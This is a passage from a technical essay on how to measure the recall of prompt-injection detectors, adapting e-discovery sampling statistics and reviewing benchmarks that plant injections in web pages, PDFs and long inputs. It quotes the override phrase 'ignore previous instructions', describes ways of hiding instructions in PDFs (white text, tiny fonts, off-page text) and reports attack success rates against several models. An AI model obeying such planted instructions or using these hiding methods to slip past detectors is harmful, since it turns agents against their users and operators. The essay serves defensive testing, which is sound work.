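The recall formula is correct only if everything in F is a real find and every miss is in the unflagged set. Both conditions can fail when a second stage checks what the first stage selected. In a typical document review, software selects probably relevant documents and lawyers accept or reject each one. If a lawyer wrongly rejects a relevant document, it is neither in F nor in the pile the software discarded, so an elusion sample from that pile can't detect the mistake. If a lawyer wrongly accepts an irrelevant document, F is too high.

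Douglas Forrest of the e-discovery company ILS shows how much this can matter in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. In his hypothetical review of five million documents, lawyers accept 250,000 and reject 750,000, and nobody reads the other four million. A sample of 2,000 unread documents contains 40 relevant ones, which implies 80,000 misses and a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. An expert then rechecks 500 accepted and 500 rejected documents and finds that 450 of the accepted ones and 200 of the rejected ones are relevant. This implies that the lawyers found only 225,000 relevant documents and wrongly rejected another 300,000, so recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

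Real reviews also show large gaps, though Forrest's own example is extreme. Lawyers would be doing very badly if 40% of their rejections were wrong, and Forrest, who advises plaintiffs, had reason to pick a striking case. He cites a 2024 comparison by Maura Grossman and four colleagues in which elusion sampling gave 91% recall and a fuller sample gave 55%, along with four other gaps of 16 to 29 points. He also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which the elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert's blind reading of a random sample from the whole collection gave 64%.

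The usual remedy comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order by magistrate judge Jeffrey Gilbert that Grossman wrote as special master. When a party uses software to select documents for review, the order requires three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review accepted as relevant,
- 500 documents that a human reviewer rejected,
- 2,000 documents that the software excluded, so that nobody read them.

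(If people read everything, there is no third group, and the second sample grows to 2,500.) The party mixes the 3,000 documents and removes any sign of which group each came from. A lawyer who knows the case decides which are relevant. Multiplying the share of relevant documents in each group's sample by the group's size gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the group contains. Recall is the estimate for the accepted group divided by the sum of the estimates for all groups.

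Under the order, an estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but no number is decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the review found. Federal courts in New Jersey and California have since ordered the same three samples where a defendant had proposed elusion sampling alone.

The order's calculation treats the collection as complete. It excludes anything that keyword filtering removed beforehand, so the recall of the whole process may be lower, as in the earlier example from Grossman and Cormack.

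### A cheap filter followed by a judge

Many injection defences have the same two stages, with a fast filter in place of the software and a language-model judge in place of the lawyers. Suppose an agent's tools return 10 million segments. The filter flags 100,000 of them, and the judge confirms 1,000 of those as injections. A security analyst then reads the three samples blind:

| | Confirmed by the judge | Cleared by the judge | Passed by the filter |
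|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 1,000 | 99,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Injections in the sample | 450 | 2 | 0 |
| Estimated injections | 900 | 396 | 0 |

An elusion test on the last column alone gives a recall of 100%, while the three samples together give 900 / 1,296, or 69%. The known losses occur at the judge, which appears to clear about 30% of the injections that the filter catches. Two hits are weak evidence for that figure, but they are a good reason to read more of what the judge cleared.

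Drawing a single sample from the two right-hand columns combined would be simpler, but with these numbers it would probably miss the problem, because a sample of 2,500 segments would contain only about 25 that the judge had cleared. The special master in *Deal Genius* combined the two groups in this way, defining the null set to include documents the reviewers had rejected. Ahmadia and colleagues consider a simple random sample of the whole collection sufficient for most document reviews, but if only one segment in 100,000 contained an injection, a random sample of 3,000 would contain none 97% of the time.

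The zero in the last column is the least reliable part of the estimate. A sample of 2,000 from 9.9 million segments could easily contain no injections even if the filter had missed thousands. If it had missed 14,800, recall would be below 6%. Calculating an interval from all three samples takes more care, but uncertainty in the last column will account for most of its width.

### Ten million segments and no hit

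How much does a sample with no hits establish? If a share E of the unflagged set contains injections, the chance that a random sample of n items contains none is

(1 − E)^n.

The 95% upper bound on elusion is the value of E at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher elusion would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − E) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small E, ln(1 − E) is very close to −E, so

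E ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, a sample of 300 items with no hits gives a 95% upper confidence bound on elusion of about 1%, and a sample of 3,000 with no hits gives a bound of about 0.1%.

Suppose a detector has found 200 injections and left 10 million segments unflagged. Analysts read a random 2,399 of the unflagged segments and find no injections. The estimated elusion is zero and the estimated recall is 100%. But the upper bound on elusion is 3 / 2,399, or about 0.125%, and 0.125% of 10 million is about 12,500 missed injections. Recall could therefore be as low as 200 / 12,700, or about 1.6%.

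To find the sample that would establish more, start from the recall R that the operator wants to show. With F injections found, the detector can have missed at most F(1 − R) / R. Dividing by U gives the highest elusion allowed, and the rule of three then gives the sample size:

n ≈ 3 × U × R / (F × (1 − R)).

For a recall of 90%, the detector can have missed at most 22 injections, and the formula gives 1.35 million segments. That is more than a tenth of the unflagged set. Since analysts never read the same segment twice, each one they clear leaves fewer places for the misses to be, and an exact calculation brings the number down to about 1.2 million. At 30 seconds per segment, reading them would take one person about five years of full-time work. Other targets, calculated the same way, look like this:

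| Recall to show | Misses allowed | Segments to read without a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | 17,000 |
| 50% | 200 | 148,000 |
| 80% | 50 | 570,000 |
| 90% | 22 | 1.2 million |
| 95% | 10 | 2.4 million |
| 99% | 2 | 6.3 million |

These sample sizes assume that the analysts find no missed injections, which is unlikely even for a good detector. A detector with a true recall of 95% would have missed 10 or 11 injections, and a sample of 1.2 million would contain at least one of them about three times in four. Finding even one lowers the recall the sample can establish from 90% to about 85%.

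A planner who expects hits therefore needs a larger sample. In the rule of three, the 3 becomes about 4.7 for one hit, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. In Bat-Leah's example, 4,000 relevant documents have been found and 100,000 are unread, so a recall of at least 75% means that elusion can be at most 1.33%. A sample of about 225 documents would be enough if none of them were relevant. But she expects an elusion of 0.65%, so she plans a sample of 1,078 with up to 7 relevant documents allowed.

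Legal samples are so much smaller because relevant documents are so much more common. The number of injections found is roughly recall times prevalence times the size of the traffic. Putting that into the formula for n leaves

n ≈ 3 / (p × (1 − R)),

where p is prevalence. The amount of traffic drops out. To show 90% recall, analysts have to read about 30 / p segments without a hit. That is 3,000 when one segment in a hundred contains an injection, and 3 million when one in 100,000 does.

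### How common injections are in real traffic

The best measurement for the open web comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The phrases matched 27,860 times. After checking the matches, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, out of 1.2 billion web addresses. That is about one page in 124,000. By website, it is 285 out of 24.8 million, or about one in 87,000. (The total of 11,700 pages in Rai's summary includes about 2,000 that the researchers found by searching two internet-scanning services for the same kind of phrase, so those pages have no meaningful denominator.)

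The true rate must be higher, since a search for known phrases misses any injection that is worded differently. But many of the confirmed injections are not attacks in the usual sense. Some ask for random numbers, and others try to stop AI systems from using the page's content. Also, 54 templates account for 95% of all the injections in the study, so an elusion sample that turned up ten misses might have found the same text ten times. The Broiler Chicken order directs lawyers to consider this question of duplicates.

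Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, looked at a less visible channel, the technical headers that a server sends with each page. In 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl, she found injection attempts, most of them pranks, from 30 sites. Dividing 30 by 217 million does not give a prevalence, because the first number counts sites and the second counts responses. Her company also checked the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites, which are meant to guide AI systems around a site, and found injection attempts in two.

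*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that a detector flagged hidden prompts in 2,030 of 196,682 real resumes, or about 1%. The detector's precision was 86.1% in an earlier check, so perhaps 1,750 of the flagged resumes contain hidden prompts, not counting any it missed. That rate is still around a thousand times the rate for web pages, presumably because applicants have an obvious motive and a good idea of who will be reading.

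Prevalence decides whether an elusion test is practical:

| Material | Injections | Out of | Rate | Sample with no hits to show 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 9,676 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 124,000 | 3.7 million |
| llms.txt files | 2 | 113,457 | 1 in 57,000 | 1.7 million |
| Resumes | 2,030 | 196,682 | 1 in 97 | 2,900 |

The rate in the middle row is based on two cases, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. For resumes, a sample about the size of the one in the Broiler Chicken case would be enough.

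Published reports on email give examples but no rate. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analyzed in October, and notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread it was. Some web reports also lack a rate. In July, the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns, with no total from which to calculate one. Google scanned Common Crawl and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, but that figure doesn't show how common they were to begin with. Google explains that counting is hard because most of the matches in its early experiments came from harmless text, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

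A crawl also measures what is on the web rather than what agents read. In both campaigns that Zscaler reported, the attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find their pages (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). An agent that follows search results may meet injections more often than one page in 124,000, while an agent that reads only a company's internal files may meet far fewer. Operators can't learn their own rate from a crawl. They could measure it directly by random sampling, but if one item in 100,000 contains an injection, analysts would have to read about 300,000 items to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

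## Confidence intervals and guarantees for recall

When injections are rare, an elusion sample contains very few or none. The recall estimate could then be far off, so a report has to include an interval with it. The usual formula for that interval works worst when the sample contains few injections. If a tester has a random sample of real injections instead, the calculation is much simpler, and a few dozen injections can be enough for a useful guarantee.

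### Why recall is harder than a simple proportion

If 30 of 100 randomly chosen emails are in French, the share of French emails can be estimated as a simple proportion, for which good confidence intervals exist. Recall is harder because its denominator includes the instructions the detector missed, and their number is estimated by scaling up from a small sample. Finding one more missed instruction in that sample can change the estimate a lot.

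*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which sampling overestimates recall on average. A search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant, so its recall is 25%. An evaluator reads a sample of 100 documents from each group. If half of the sampled returned documents are relevant, the recall estimate is 25% when the other sample contains three relevant documents, 33% when it contains two, 50% when it contains one and 100% when it contains none. The average estimate over all possible samples is 31%.

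The usual normal interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that estimates follow a symmetric bell curve. Suppose a detector flags 900 segments, and analysts confirm that all 900 contain injections. They then read a random 2,400 of the 240,000 unflagged segments and find one injection. Each sampled segment represents 100 unflagged ones, so the estimated number of misses is 100 and estimated recall is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. The standard error of the number of misses is also about 100, or about 9 percentage points of recall. The normal interval therefore runs from 72% to 108%, even though recall cannot exceed 100%.

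The formula does even worse when there are no hits, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If the detector had really missed 100 injections, there would still be no hits 37% of the time.

This also happens in practice. The organizers of the TREC Legal Track, a research exercise in which teams search the same documents, reported normal intervals for recall. For one team in 2009, Webber's version of the formula gives an interval of 49% to 107%, even though the team had missed several documents already known to be relevant.

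Biswas and Liu both use the bootstrap for their injection detectors. They redraw the test sample from itself 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This avoids assuming a bell curve, but it has the same problem with zeros: if the sample contains no misses, no redrawn sample will either, so the interval has zero width. This matters little in these two studies, where most of the detectors missed many attacks, but it would matter for a very good detector.

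### Webber's comparison of nine methods

Webber simulated nine ways of calculating a 95% interval. He generated collections with a known recall, drew 1,000 samples from each, and counted how often the interval contained the true value. This share is the interval's coverage, and it should be close to 95%. He used three scenarios:

- a neutral one, with up to 4 million documents, of which between 2% and 80% are relevant,
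- a legal one modelled on TREC, with 500,000 to 50 million documents, of which between 0.3% and 11.5% are relevant,
- a small one, with 1,000 to 10,000 documents and samples that cover a large part of them.

The last column below gives the typical distance between actual coverage and 95% in the legal scenario, in percentage points:

| Method | Neutral | Legal | Small | Typical error, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
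| Recall as a simple proportion | 90% | 70% | 93% | 39.5 |
| Normal | 94% | 86% | 93% | 19.7 |
| Normal, adding 1 to each count | 95% | 90% | 95% | 9.2 |
| Normal, adding 2 to each count | 95% | 83% | 93% | 19.3 |
| Koopman's ratio of two proportions | 95% | 95% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Beta | 95% | 95% | 92% | 1.4 |
| Beta-binomial, uniform prior | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.3 |
| Beta-binomial, most conservative prior | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.5 |
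| Beta-binomial, half prior | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.4 |

The normal interval looks tolerable in the neutral scenario but fails in the legal one, where relevant documents are scarce. Adding imaginary documents to the counts so that none is zero only partly fixes this problem. Koopman's method and the beta method do well until the sample is a large part of the collection.

Webber recommends the beta-binomial method with the half prior. It works like this:

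1. For each pile, start from a prior worth half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one.
2. Update it with the sample to get a probability for every possible number of relevant documents in the pile.
3. Draw one number at random for each pile and calculate recall from the two.
4. Repeat this 40,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results. If the sample of unretrieved documents had no hits, set the upper limit to 100%.

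For the detector with one hit in 2,400, this gives an interval of about 66% to 99%.

The case for the half prior over the uniform one is weak. The uniform prior was slightly more accurate overall, but it tended to understate recall, and Webber preferred the half prior because it was better balanced. The choice matters more for injections because they are much rarer. Even the lowest prevalence in his legal scenario is several hundred times the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages. If the analysts had found no injections in their 2,400 segments, changing only the prior would move the lower limit on recall from about 78% with the half prior to 71% with the uniform one.

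Webber also simulated ways to divide 5,000 labels between returned and unreturned documents when a search has returned 500,000 of 5 million. Giving 20% of the labels to the returned documents and 80% to the rest came close to the narrowest recall interval at every level of recall and precision he tried, though it leaves precision less certain. If analysts already check everything a detector flags, all further labels can go to the unflagged set. Even good intervals are often wide. In the legal scenario, the recommended interval averaged 28 points wide with samples that averaged about 4,000 documents in total.

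### A simpler range, and a guaranteed lower bound

Lawyers may have trouble explaining 40,000 random draws to a judge. Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes about document search, proposed a simpler method in the e-Discovery Team blog's *Introducing "ei-Recall"*. His method takes the exact 95% interval for elusion, converts its endpoints into a low and a high number of misses, and puts each into the recall formula, as Bat-Leah did in her example. One hit in a sample of 2,400 is consistent with about 3 to 557 misses among 240,000 segments, so recall is between 62% and 99.7%. Losey concedes that Webber's calculation is slightly more accurate, but anyone can check Losey's with an online binomial calculator. He advises against samples smaller than 1,500 in any sizable legal search.

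The method needs a verified count of finds, because false finds inflate recall, as in Forrest's example. Losey has reviewers check the documents several times before production, so he treats nearly all of them as relevant. He also allows the sample to leave out the documents that the software ranked lowest, since mistakes there are unlikely. That seems risky for injections, because attackers try to get those low scores, and the recall range would ignore any misses among the excluded items. In her ACEDS article, Bat-Leah advises disclosing that such a range comes from the elusion rate, because the calculation makes its own assumptions.

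Webber's intervals aim for 95% coverage on average, and he left guaranteed bounds and one-sided bounds to future work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) supply both in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Their lower bound is almost the same as the bottom of Losey's range if people have checked every flagged item. The main difference is that their bound puts the whole 5% chance of error on the lower side, which raises the lower bound in the example from 62% to about 66%. If the flagged set is too large to check in full, they combine a lower bound on the injections in it with an upper bound on the injections in the unflagged set, and the two chances of error add up to 5%. Giving the unflagged side the larger share of that 5% can tighten the result, but the tester has to choose the split before seeing the labels.

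They also prove that no formula can make up for a small sample. Labels from the flagged set alone cannot limit the number of misses, because those labels would be the same even if every unflagged item were an injection. In the earlier example, with 10 million unflagged segments and 200 injections found, showing 90% recall required reading about 1.2 million unflagged segments without finding an injection. By their theorem, any audit that keeps the error rate at 5% wherever the misses are, and always passes a detector with no misses, must read at least 413,000 unflagged segments on average when there are no misses.

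### When the sample consists of injections

Recall is much easier to estimate if a tester has a random sample of real or planted injections from the population of interest. The estimate is then the proportion of the sample that the detector catches, and the number of harmless segments no longer matters.

The exact lower bound for a proportion comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934). If the detector catches k of n injections, the 95% lower bound is the recall at which the chance of catching k or more is 5%. At any lower recall, that chance is smaller. For example, if a detector catches 95 of 100 injections, the bound is 89.8%.

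If the detector misses none, the calculation is short. A detector with recall R catches all n injections with probability R^n, so the bound is the value of R for which R^n = 0.05. Solving for n gives the sample needed to show a given recall:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R), rounded up.

| Recall to show | Injections needed with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
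| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Demonstrating each extra nine of recall (99.9% instead of 99%, for example) takes about ten times as many injections. The same arithmetic applies to other rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the figures 299 and 2,995 for tests of whether a model produces harmful outputs.

The width of a confidence interval depends heavily on the sample size. In Rai's main result, a detector caught 309 of 311 malicious records, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 97.7% to 99.8%. (The Wilson interval is an approximation that also works well near 100%.) The same test set had only six records in a middle category, "suspicious". The detector labelled one of them correctly, which gives an interval of 3% to 56%.

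All of these numbers assume that the injections are independent. If 25 of them are rewordings of one template, a detector that catches one will probably catch most of the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 items per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A sample of 299 injections is equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and catching all of them gives a lower bound on recall of about 97% instead of 99%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a model of the clustering for the final bound. The correction could easily be large for injections copied from the web, since most of the known ones come from a few dozen templates.

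### Setting a threshold from ranked injections

A tester can also use a sample of injections to set the detector's threshold. If the tester lowers the threshold just until the detector catches the desired share of the sample, recall on other injections will, on average, be below that share. For example, a threshold set at the eighth-highest score among ten sampled injections catches 80% of the sample, but its average recall on other injections is 8 / 11, or 73%.

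Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, solve the equivalent problem in document review. Software ranks the documents, lawyers read down the ranking, and someone has to decide when they can stop. Before the review starts, other reviewers draw a random sample of the collection and label it. The sample contains r relevant documents. The lawyers stop when they have reached the j-th of these, where j is the smallest number that satisfies

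Σ (from k = 0 to j − 1) C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 0.95.

t is the recall target, and C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. The sum is the probability that fewer than j of the r sampled documents come before the point in the ranking where recall reaches t. When this probability is at least 95%, the j-th sampled document is at or beyond that point at least 95% of the time. Lewis and colleagues call this the quantile binomial confidence bound (QBCB) rule and note that it also works for rankings produced by text classifiers.

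For a detector, the tester scores the sampled injections, sorts them from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold at the j-th score. The detector then flags everything with that score or higher. With a target of 80%, their values of j give these thresholds:

| Injections in the sample | Threshold at the score of the | Share of sample flagged | 95% upper bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14th | 100% | 100% |
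| 22 | 21st | 95% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 28th | 93% | 98.8% |
| 50 | 45th | 90% | 96.0% |
| 158 | 135th | 85% | 89.8% |
| 457 | 380th | 83% | 86.0% |

The guarantee means that if testers repeatedly drew random samples of this size from the same population of injections and set the threshold this way each time, at least 95% of the thresholds would catch 80% or more of that population. This holds for any distribution of scores, but only if the testers fix the detector, the target and j before seeing the sample's scores.

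The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and it doesn't apply to a different population of attacks or to each group within a mixed one. A threshold that catches 80% of injections overall could catch a much smaller share of those in very long inputs. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which tests a defence for a standard way of connecting agents to tools, reports recall of 94.8% overall, but 86.2% on original malicious records, 97.0% on transformed ones and 99.9% on those labelled synthetic. The confidence intervals for the three groups do not overlap, so the overall figure depends mostly on the mix of records.

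Every row of the table meets the 80% target with the same confidence, but a larger sample reduces overshoot. In document review, overshooting means reading more documents, and relevant ones become scarcer further down the ranking. Lewis and colleagues tested this on nine categories of news stories, with 100 random samples at each size. In one category of medium frequency and difficulty, the largest review with 14 relevant documents in the sample required reading 14 times as many documents as the largest review with 30. But the smallest sample required the least reading overall for stories about Algeria, because they were so rare that finding each one for the sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant documents.

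A detector that overshoots its recall target has a lower threshold than it needs, which causes more false alarms. For the earlier illustrative detector with bell-curve scores, a threshold with exactly 80% recall would flag 0.28% of harmless segments. With 457 sampled injections, the average recall is 83%, which corresponds to flagging 0.4% of harmless segments. With 14, the average recall is 93%, which corresponds to flagging 1.8%.

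Slightly larger samples don't always help, because j has to be a whole number. With 21 injections, the threshold has to be set to catch all of them, but with 22 it can miss one. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticizes the rule for ignoring the cost of reaching its target. The formula has no term for cost, but Lewis and colleagues do recommend considering cost when choosing the sample size.

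### Testing until the number passes

The 95% in these methods refers to one test, planned in advance. Suppose a company tests for 90% recall using 29 injections, with no misses allowed. A detector with recall just below 90% will pass 4.7% of the time, as intended. But a detector with 95% recall will fail 77% of the time, so the company will be tempted to make a small change and try again. If the changes leave recall just below 90%, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 38%, even with fresh injections each time. If the company reported only the successful attempt, it would still state 95% confidence.

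The same thing happens in document review. As Lewis and colleagues describe it, a team stops when it believes it has found most of the relevant documents, then samples the rest. If the sample contains a relevant document, the team uses the sample as training data, resumes the review, and tests again later. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* finds that tests allowing no relevant documents in the sample are biased in practice and likely to fail even when recall is adequate. He proposes a test with several planned stages instead.

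Checking a growing sample after every label has the same effect. If the tester keeps adding labels for long enough, an ordinary 95% bound will be too high at some point, and a tester who stops at the first good result is more likely to stop then.

If the number of attempts is known in advance, the tester can divide the 5% chance of error among them. With ten attempts, each gets 0.5% and needs 51 injections without a miss instead of 29. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to choose a prompt for a language-model judge. It fixes a set of candidate prompts, calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound on each one's miss rate from the same labelled attacks, and divides the chance of error by the number of candidates. Among the prompts whose bound is low enough, it chooses the one that flags harmless text least often.

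A confidence sequence gives an interval after every label, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true recall, so the tester can check the results any number of times. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that recall is 90% or lower. She starts with $1 and guesses that the true recall is 97%. Each catch multiplies her money by 0.97 / 0.90, or about 1.078, and each miss multiplies it by 0.03 / 0.10, or 0.3. If recall is exactly 90%, her average gain is zero, because 0.9 × 1.078 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1. If it is lower, she loses on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, she has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If she does reach it, the tester can reject the claim with 95% confidence, however many times anyone has checked the results.

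The gambler needs 40 catches in a row to reach $20. One miss raises the total to 58 injections, and two misses raise it to 75. Fixed-size tests that allow zero, one or two misses need only 29, 46 or 61 injections, but the tester has to choose one before starting and can't switch. The gambler also has to choose her guess of 97% before seeing the data, though a poor guess makes the test slower, not invalid. If she guesses 100%, she reaches $20 after 29 catches but loses everything at the first miss, so her bet is the same as the fixed-size test that allows no misses. To get the whole sequence of intervals, the tester runs a bet like this against every possible value of recall. The current interval consists of the values that the tester has not yet rejected.

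A confidence sequence remains valid when developers check the results repeatedly, as long as the detector doesn't change. If they study the misses and retrain, they can't use the old labels to certify the new version, because those labels helped shape it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require either fresh labels for each new version or a method for repeated testing planned from the start. With fresh labels alone, each test is valid, but the chance of at least one false pass still grows as more versions are tested.

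Jawad and colleagues also have a method for reusing one set of labelled attacks while a language model keeps rewriting the judge's prompt. For each new prompt, the software calculates a bound from the training data and checks it against the protected labels. If the bound holds, the software reports only that to the search. If it fails, the software reports a rounded result and deducts from a fixed budget. The search has to stop when the budget runs out.

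## Measuring recall with planted instructions

A few dozen injections can be enough for a useful lower bound on recall, but operators rarely have a random sample of real ones. Testers can instead insert known instructions into harmless inputs, run the detector, and count how many it flags. They don't have to search the unflagged set for misses, because they already know where every instruction is. However, the result applies to real attacks only if those are about as easy to detect as the planted instructions.

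Software testers used the same idea in the 1970s. They added known bugs to a program at random and used the share that nobody found to estimate how many real bugs remained. For example, if testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 real ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, the program had about 50 real bugs, of which about 10 remain.

Bombs and guns are so rare in baggage that airport screening software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of them into the images of some passengers' bags. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many countries require this, and it also helps to identify screeners who miss too many threats. But some of the images look unrealistic, because of visual artifacts or implausible scenarios. A screener who notices an artifact may get credit for finding a bomb they would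 otherwise have missed, and planted instructions can similarly have unrealistic features that make them easier for a detector to catch.

### Choosing the documents and the instructions

Testers first need harmless documents to plant instructions in. A random sample of the operator's own traffic is best, because the surrounding text affects detector scores. Biswas found that ProtectAI's classifier scored the same instructions much lower in a coherent document than in padding. Privacy rules may prevent testers from using real documents unaltered. For *BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark of web pages, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept real injections word for word and had a language model replace the personal details around them. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) instead generated 4,983 one-page documents from fourteen templates. Generated documents give testers complete control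 but are tidier than real files.

Measured recall can depend largely on how the planted instructions are worded. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the keyword patterns of prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. On average, the patterns caught about 99% of attempts to steal data and 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 37% of subtle attacks that read like ordinary requests. A tester could therefore get almost any recall between 37% and 99% by changing the mix of attacks.

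The goal of the planted instruction can also affect measured recall. In documents, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 gave harmful instructions an average score of 0.072 and harmless-sounding ones 0.005, according to Biswas. A test that uses only harmless goals, such as making the agent answer in another language, could therefore understate recall on harmful attacks. Testers may prefer harmless goals in case an agent obeys, but they can use realistic ones safely if they run the detector on stored copies of the inputs with no agent attached.

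Testers should also place plants at random positions. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that position made no measurable difference to DeFuse, which scores small windows, but the guardrails in *LongGuard*, which read the whole input, did worse when the injection was in the middle. Even large benchmarks can have very few plants in some positions. Only 41 of the 38,675 injections in BrowseSafe++ are at the end of a long document, and 10 of those are in the test set. If a detector caught all 10, the 95% lower bound on its recall there would be only 74%. To test the effect of length, testers can use the design described earlier, with the same plants at every length and a fixed false positive rate for whole inputs.

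Attackers often hide instructions from human readers. Thienpreecha and Subramanian put text outside the visible page, in white, in a tiny font or in a mode that PDF viewers don't display. They then checked that the page still looked normal and that software could extract the text. Testers should insert hidden instructions like these in the original file, before any software converts it for the agent. Conversion may remove the instruction, leaving nothing to detect, or it may keep the instruction but discard the evidence that it was hidden, which makes it harder to detect. If an instruction reaches the agent but not the detector, it counts as a miss.

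### Clean copies

Every planted document should have a clean copy. Testers can use the clean copies to measure the false positive rate on the same kind of material and to help check whether the detector has learned a shortcut. In CrackedPDFs, a simple word-frequency model got a perfect score on documents it had not seen, but it failed the researchers' checks for shortcuts. It had probably learned quirks of how they made the planted files. To avoid this, testers can edit the clean copy the same way as the planted one, but insert harmless text instead of an instruction.

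Comparing each planted document with its clean copy also shows which alarms the plants caused. Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 planted documents, so its recall appears to be 90%. It also flags 600 of the clean copies, and the planted versions of all 600 are among the 900. Those 600 alarms would have happened without the plants. In the other 400 pairs, the detector caught 300 plants, or 75%.

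### Pairs that differ in length

*MINE* introduced the LC-Inj-SQuAD benchmark to isolate the effect of input length. The researchers began with 900 short passages, each paired with a question it answers. They had GPT-5.4-mini find the sentence containing the answer, then expand the text before and after it into passages of 1,500 to 2,000 words each, without giving the answer away. After quality checks, 694 short inputs remained, each paired with a long version on the same topic that averaged 4,032 words (range 3,376 to 4,734). The researchers tested the short and long versions with the same five styles of attack.

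One simple defence tells the model not to follow instructions in the data. With this defence, attacks on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 43% of the time in short inputs and 81% in long ones. Attacks on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters succeeded 71% of the time at both lengths. The effect of length therefore depends on the model, and this is hard to see without paired inputs.

*MINE* reports attack success and the accuracy of the model's answers, but not recall. One trained detector, which removes the text it flags, reduced attack success to zero on both short and long inputs. But when the attack took the form of a conversation that gradually changed the topic, Llama answered only 4% of the questions correctly with short inputs and 20% with long ones. The detector was apparently deleting the harmless text along with the attack. A recall test on this benchmark would need a record of what the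 detector flags in planted and clean inputs at both lengths. Even then, it would give only two points on the curve of recall against input length, since all the long inputs are about the same length.

### The same web page in several forms

An agent may read a web page as HTML source, as Markdown (plain text with light formatting), as an accessibility tree (an outline of the page made for screen readers) or as a screenshot. BrowseSafe++ has 38,675 pairs of attacked and clean pages in all four forms. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection comes from a page that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

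Chen and colleagues trained a small text detector on 29,500 pairs and tested it on the other 9,175. With thresholds chosen for a low false positive rate, it had these results:

| Form of the page | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.83% | 97.2% |
| Markdown | 0.88% | 83.5% |
| Accessibility tree | 1.24% | 83.5% |

The recall figures are derived from the F1 scores and false positive rates that Chen and colleagues report, using the fact that half of the test pages contain injections. The injections are the same in every row, and a check confirmed that each one was present in every version of the page. The miss rate was still about six times as high for Markdown as for HTML, so recall measured on HTML is a poor guide to the safety of an agent that reads Markdown.

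Detectors also catch different attacks in different text forms. GPT-OSS 20B, a general-purpose model acting as a judge, caught at most 74% of the attacks in any one form, but 88% when a flag on any of the three forms counted as a catch. Running a detector on all three would also add false alarms.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark uses real injections, which makes it more realistic than most, but the way they collected them favours detectors. A page became a candidate only if the agent's existing classifier flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns. Three language models then judged each candidate twice, and it needed at least four of the six votes to count as an injection. Because the benchmark excludes injections that the classifier and the patterns all missed, recall on these pages is probably higher than recall on everything the agent encountered. GPT-5.5 was both one of the three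 judges and one of the detectors tested, which gives it a further advantage.

### A perfect score that did not last

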